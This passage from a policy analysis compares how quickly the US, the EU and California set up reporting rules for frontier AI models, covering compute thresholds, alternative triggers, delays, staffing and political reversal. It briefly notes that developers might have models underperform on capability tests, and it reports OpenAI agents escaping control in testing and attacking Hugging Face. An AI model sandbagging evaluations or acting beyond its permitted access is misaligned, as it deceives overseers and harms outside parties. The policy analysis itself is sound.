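The thresholds may have stayed the same partly because there are arguments for both raising and lowering them. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030, and concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. But improving efficiency is a reason to lower it, because a dangerous ability that once required 10^26 operations will later require far fewer. A law aimed at the most advanced models of the day, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is, should raise its threshold as those models advance, while one aimed at a fixed danger, such as help with biological weapons, should lower it. California's definition of catastrophic risk is of the second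 kind, so raising the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs would defeat the law's purpose.

### Compute as a filter, and the alternatives

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible triggers by when they can first be measured, how easy they are to measure, and whether an outsider can verify them. Compute does well on the first two criteria and fairly well on the third. Outside verification matters because an earlier AI policy in New York largely failed when companies could decide for themselves whether it applied, and many decided it didn't.

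They still advise against using compute alone. Like Heim and Koessler, they suggest that it may work best as an easy first screen. That argument suits a notification duty, but it is weaker where the threshold alone determines coverage, as in SB 53, because no second step brings in a capable model that falls below the threshold at 5 × 10^25 operations.

A trigger based on capability would measure the danger more directly. A law could cover any model that reaches a certain score at finding software vulnerabilities. But like the federal government's classified benchmarks, this trigger would give no warning before training, so it suits decisions about release better than notice of a training run. It would also need tests that people trust, and a developer would have some reason to let its model do badly on them.

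Spending on training is the easiest alternative to explain, and California's vetoed SB 1047 used a figure of $100 million. But a cost threshold has most of the same weaknesses as a compute threshold. In Epoch AI's illustration, the older recipe costs $202 million and the newer one $22 million for the same performance, so a $100 million threshold would cover only the older one. Bommasani and colleagues also say that costs are difficult to compare between developers. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would be harder to avoid, since OpenAI's spending rose while its flagship run shrank. It would cover a developer whatever the size of its latest model, though officials would need access to the company's accounts.

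Developer size is a poor trigger by itself. By head count, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small beside established companies that are only experimenting with AI, and DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model. Revenue works better as a second condition, and SB 53 uses it this way to exempt smaller developers from its heavier duties.

Lawmakers could also count users. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Counting users would identify models that many people depend on, but it would miss any model that a company keeps for its own research, and the developer of an openly published model may not know how many people use it.

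The EU's law already allows the combination that Bommasani and colleagues favor, because the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. Designation is the main protection against a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but the Commission has not yet announced any designations.

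## What slowed the reporting rules

The table compares the four regimes across the six milestones. The two numbers in brackets are the days since the first formal proposal and since the binding decision. The binding decision was President Biden's signature for the survey, the AI Act's entry into force for the EU, and Governor Newsom's signature for California. The US rule has no counts because BIS never issued a final version.

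| Milestone | US survey | US proposed rule | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | October 30, 2023 | September 11, 2024 | April 21, 2021 | January 7, 2025 |
| 1. Legal basis exists | October 30, 2023 (0 / 0) | October 30, 2023 (the order behind it) | August 1, 2024 (1,198 / 0) | September 29, 2025 (265 / 0) |
| 2. Duty applicable | January 26, 2024 (88 / 88) | Never | August 2, 2025 (1,564 / 366) | January 1, 2026 (359 / 94) |
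| 3. First report received | By September 11, 2024 (at most 317 / 317) | Never | Very likely, but unconfirmed | By May 2026 (at most 509 / 244) |
| 4. Duty enforceable | January 26, 2024 (88 / 88) | Never | August 2, 2026 (1,929 / 731) | January 1, 2026, for large developers (359 / 94) |
| 5. Content checked | No known check | Never | No known check of a notice | No known check by the state |
| 6. Survives a change of government | No | No | Untested | Untested |

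The survey's two counts are the same for an executive order because it has no public draft stage. The first date for SB 53 comes from ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, although the bill did not include the disclosure duties until July.

The survey took the least time to reach the day companies had to comply, followed by California and then the EU, whether counted from the proposal or the decision. From the proposal, California took about four times as long as the survey and the EU nearly 18 times as long. From the decision, California took only six days longer than the survey, while the EU took about four times as long. Most of the difference therefore arose before the binding decisions.

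The ranking changes if the count starts when lawmakers first considered a compute threshold. The EU's 2021 draft had no threshold, and negotiators announced one in December 2023. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. That bill was later vetoed, but it already used the figure of 10^26 operations. From those dates, the EU took 602 days to make its duty applicable and California took 694.

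The ranking also changes if it counts only regimes that are fully "in place", which excludes the one-time survey. California met this test by May 2026. The EU met it on August 2, 2026, if at least one developer had sent a notice by then.

### Legal authority

A lack of legal authority may have caused the delays. The agency behind the survey moved quickly, using a power Congress had granted in 1950. The EU and California needed new laws, and each spent about three quarters of the time between its first proposal and the start of the reporting duty on making the law.

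The EU's figure overstates the effect, because lawmakers spent most of those 1,198 days arguing about other parts of a very large bill. The Act entered into force 236 days after they agreed on the threshold.

Existing authority made a fast start possible but didn't guarantee one. The exception is the US proposed rule, which BIS drafted under the same section of the Defense Production Act and the same executive order as the survey but never finished.

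### Procedure

If procedure slowed the rules, a questionnaire to selected companies should take less time than a regulation that binds everyone who meets its criteria. BIS worked on both under the same order and statute, so comparing them is close to a controlled comparison. It sent the questionnaire in 88 days and had not finished the regulation after 448 days.

Legally required steps explain only part of the delay. The comment period lasted 30 days, while BIS took 229 days to publish the draft after sending the survey. White House review probably took some of that time, but no statute required a gap that long.

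Mandatory waiting periods did cause delays elsewhere under the same Act. Russell describes a voluntary agreement that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made with industry during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. FEMA struggled to establish the agreement in time for it to have a meaningful effect. Its officials blamed the delay at least partly on minimum waiting periods, such as the one for the Attorney General's approval, and in November 2024 FEMA asked Congress to make these periods more flexible.

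Deadlines probably mattered as much as the number of procedural steps. A California bill has to pass through committees and two chambers, yet the Assembly passed SB 53 only 65 days after Wiener announced its expansion into a transparency law. The Legislature was working toward the end of its session. BIS also had a deadline for its survey, because the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The order set no date for a final regulation, and the work then slowed.

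### Staff, money and secure systems

In the United States and California, companies started reporting before agencies had hired people and built systems to handle the reports, which suggests that a lack of agency capacity did not delay reporting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran the survey before it asked for money for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Export Administration* reports that BIS sought $5.605 million and three new positions for fiscal year 2025 to carry out section 4.2 of Biden's order. The bureau's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) also lists implementation of the order as a separate program change. The administration released the budget request 45 days after the survey went out. The request covered a fiscal year that began in October 2024, when BIS already had answers to the survey. Congress was funding the government through stopgap laws at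 that point, so BIS probably did not receive the extra money before Trump revoked the order.

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2024 and asked for $223 million for 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeks 17% Budget Hike in FY 2025* (2024). The money for section 4.2 would have been only about 2.5% of the requested total. The Federal Register lists the Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security as the contact for the draft rule, and the same office presumably ran the survey. BIS does not appear to have published how many staff worked on either. *Export Controls* (2025), a report from GAO, Congress's auditor, urged the Commerce Department to improve workforce planning, but it dealt with export controls, which were BIS's main job.

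Cal OES also started without dedicated funding. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the administration explained that the fiscal analysis had omitted the agency's costs because the Assembly moved incident reports to Cal OES late in the life of the bill. Funding came in the budget for the fiscal year starting July 1, 2026, six months after the duties began. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists $618,000 a year and two positions for the reporting channels. The governor's proposed budget for the whole agency was $3 billion and 1,914 positions.

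The state Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, received $2.2 million and eight positions. It had estimated that it would need eight staff when it still expected to review incident reports, and it got the same number even though that work moved elsewhere. In total, California has ten new positions for the law.

The European AI Office is much larger. In May 2024 the European Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had about 125 staff, hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, and had not yet hired a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with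 technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe.

By August 2026 the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employed 71 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expected to add about 40 positions across the two units in 2027, bringing the total to roughly 111. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The workload may also grow because the Digital Omnibus's changes include centralized oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models, according to a paper from the Council of the European Union.

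Staff shortages did not clearly delay the receipt of any report. Companies answered the survey before BIS had its new positions, and the EU's reporting duty began on schedule while senior posts in the AI Office were still empty. An agency needs little more than an inbox to receive a notice. BIS went ahead with its survey even though it lacked a secure system, and eight months after sending it, the agency was still asking the public how to store sensitive answers.

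Cal OES may have opened its reporting portal some months after the duties began, which would have left developers without a proper channel for part of the year. A shortage of staff may also have slowed the drafting of the US rule, since BIS wanted some of the $5.6 million for developing regulations. If so, the shortage delayed reports that companies would otherwise have sent.

Staffing had a clearer effect on what officials could do with the reports. The European Commission used the transition year to prepare for enforcement, and no jurisdiction is known to have checked a developer's compute estimate. Cal OES has two positions for receiving and reviewing reports, so it is unlikely to start checking estimates soon.

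### Opposition from companies and politicians

Opposition explains one long delay well. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 came 459 days before SB 53's duties began. If he had signed it, California would have had a law on frontier models much sooner, though SB 1047's heavier duties could have taken longer to set up.

Elsewhere, stronger opposition did not reliably mean slower rules. The Assembly passed SB 53 while industry groups were still opposing it or demanding changes. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but this did not change the date of the duty to notify. The US draft rule failed because a new president opposed it, although industry groups had wanted only to soften it.

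Opponents changed the content of these laws more than their timing. According to Stanford Law School, mandatory audits, limits on deployment and a regulatory board were rejected in California's political process. These provisions would have taken the longest to set up, so SB 53 looks quick partly because opponents had removed them.

### Planned waiting periods

In the EU, the delay appears to have been deliberate. The AI Act itself set the full 731 days between its entry into force and the start of enforcement. Its dates did not change even though the code of practice was 69 days late and the AI Office was still hiring, which is what we would expect if lawmakers had chosen the delay.

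California's wait was also fixed in advance, because most new laws there take effect on January 1 by default. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a faster start requires an urgency clause with a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. SB 53 waited only about three months because Newsom signed it in late September. A bill signed in February would normally wait until the following January.

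The US rule is again the exception. It was slow without ever reaching a transition period.

Planned dates can also move when the preparations are difficult enough. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. According to Lawfare, the Commission had proposed tying that delay to whether technical standards and the bodies that assess product compliance were ready. The duty to notify did not depend on these standards or bodies, and its date stayed the same.

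### The 2024 election

The five explanations are about why a rule arrives late, whereas the 2024 US election ended a project that was still under way. BIS therefore needed at least the 448 days between Biden's order and its revocation. It might have finished in the spring of 2025, or it might have taken much longer, given that its rule on cloud companies was still a proposal 266 days after comments closed.

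A fair assessment of BIS's procedure would compare 88 days with some unknown number of days above 448, because comparing 88 days with "never" makes rulemaking look hopeless. Slow drafting left the rule exposed to the election, but it did not decide what happened to the rule.

Europeans also elected a new Parliament in June 2024, but the old one had already approved the AI Act, and the new members could not repeal it by themselves.

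### How easily each regime can be undone

| Legal form | Who can end it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day |
| Final US regulation | The agency, usually after public comment; Congress; a court | The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule was unfinished ten months after its announcement |
| State statute | The Legislature and governor; Congress; a court | SB 53 remains in force |
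| EU regulation | The Parliament and the member states, after a Commission proposal; the Court of Justice | Lawmakers amended the AI Act in under eight months but left the duty to notify alone |

An EU regulation is harder to undo than an executive order, but it isn't permanent. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to law, while the original AI Act took more than three years. Lawmakers could have weakened the duty to notify in the same bill but didn't. This is some evidence that the duty has support, or at least that nobody powerful thought it was worth fighting.

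Congress can override state law, so SB 53 faces a threat that the EU's law does not. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* noted in 2025 that Congress was debating limits on state action while California was preparing its bill. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. Wiener announced the expanded version of SB 53 eight days later.

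Supporters of an override then tried and failed to attach one to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53's duties began, Trump ordered the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses says the task force targets California's laws, among others. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge. No court is known to have blocked SB 53.

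Attempts to override state laws continued in 2026 with the Senate draft, which would also let the federal government block unsafe models. Depending on its final text, the bill might replace California's disclosure duties with stronger federal ones or remove them.

California has prepared for a long dispute with the federal government. The Assembly Budget Committee's report includes $10 million a year through 2028–29 to defend the state against "unlawful federal actions" of all kinds, more than three times what the state is spending on SB 53.

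### Could heavier supervision be just as quick?

The speed of the survey and of SB 53 suggests an encouraging argument for people who want stricter oversight:

1. BIS surveyed leading developers 88 days after Biden's order, and California's duties began 94 days after Newsom signed them.
2. Inspections or licenses would apply to much the same companies.
3. A determined government could therefore introduce inspections or licenses within months as well.

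Reporting was quick because the rules covered few firms, those firms already had the information, and they could go ahead without waiting for approval.

The small number of firms would help any regime. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and an inspector could visit 15 companies. But the work of inspection also grows with the number of models, versions and incidents, and OpenAI alone acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Having few firms would therefore help inspection and licensing less than it helps reporting, though it would still help.

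The claim that firms already have the information is wrong for inspection. A company knows roughly how much compute it used and who can access its model's weights, so it can report this in a few days. An inspector's job is partly to find out what the company doesn't know or would rather not report. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face called. Moses argues that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, and therefore wants laboratories to accept more outside evaluators. Inspection would also require somebody to design the tests, recruit people who can run them and get secure access to the models, none of which was necessary for the survey.

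Licensing, by definition, requires approval. The government would need a standard for what is safe enough, an official to apply it and a way to appeal. Staff shortages, which so far have limited only the use of reports, would also delay the companies themselves. A developer can carry on as before if Cal OES takes six months to read a summary, but it would have to wait if a licensing office took six months to read an application, and it would probably complain to politicians.

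Lawmakers appear to expect heavier supervision to take years to set up. The audit requirement later dropped from SB 53 would have started in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Had it stayed in the law, the same companies would have had 94 days to prepare for disclosure and more than four years to prepare for audits. California's newer laws on auditors also move slowly. According to Moses, the state has until May 1, 2027 to set criteria for independent verification organizations, and the mandatory registry of AI auditors starts in 2029. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

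These dates could be later than necessary. Legislators chose them before the incidents of 2026, and an authority that already has staff can move faster. The AI Office sent its first formal requests 22 days after its powers began, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two leading models within 39 days. But the AI Office had spent two years hiring by then, so its example supports earlier dates only for governments that start building an authority early.

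Some stronger powers might also be quick to create. Officials don't need a permanent inspectorate to order an emergency shutdown, though the company has to be able to obey. That power is among the November recommendations from California Governor Gavin Newsom. The report containing them took 61 days from his order, two days longer than the deadline Moses gives. Turning the report into law comes next and is slower.

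### The case for going slowly

Critics of early regulation see much of this delay as useful. According to the Assembly committee's summary, they argue that the evidence is still too limited to justify rules and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The committee also quotes an earlier International AI Safety Report, which warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Even Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support disclosure laws, share part of this concern.

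These critics can point to California as a good example. In the nine months between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his experts' final report, according to Fisher Phillips, models advanced faster than even AI leaders had projected, and developers acknowledged in their own reports that risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy had risen. The state got a simpler law with more evidence behind it, and companies avoided the cost of preparing for a regulatory board and audits that might have been badly designed.

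BIS believed in September 2024 that almost no existing model exceeded the US rule's threshold, so finishing the rule a few months earlier would have brought little immediate benefit. Commenters also found defects in the rule, such as the plan to receive sensitive information by ordinary email. If BIS had issued a binding rule in January 2024, companies would have had to comply with it despite these defects until BIS fixed them.

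One democratic argument for a slower process is that Mehra's objection to using a Korean War statute for AI deserved an answer before companies took on a permanent duty that Congress had never voted for. A slower process also gave voters a chance to choose a president who opposed the rule. On this view, the rule's end was a legitimate result rather than an accident.

Europe's experience with high-risk AI systems supports the same conclusion. Lawmakers set a compliance date before the technical standards existed, then had to postpone it. The postponement rewarded companies that had waited, because those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

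These arguments are strongest against audits, bans and licenses, where mistakes do more harm. They are weaker against reporting, which was less burdensome and would have supplied some of the evidence that critics said was missing. In the American case, the 30-day comment period was one of the shortest parts of the procedure and the most useful, because commenters identified the rule's defects. BIS could therefore have published its draft much earlier and kept nearly all the benefits of consultation.

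The procedure also ended without a judgment on whether the burden was justified. BIS did not publish a response to the comments, and Trump's revocation of the order contained no specific assessment of the reporting rule. The democratic argument is stronger on this point than the argument from careful procedure, because an election stopped the rule, not a review of the evidence.
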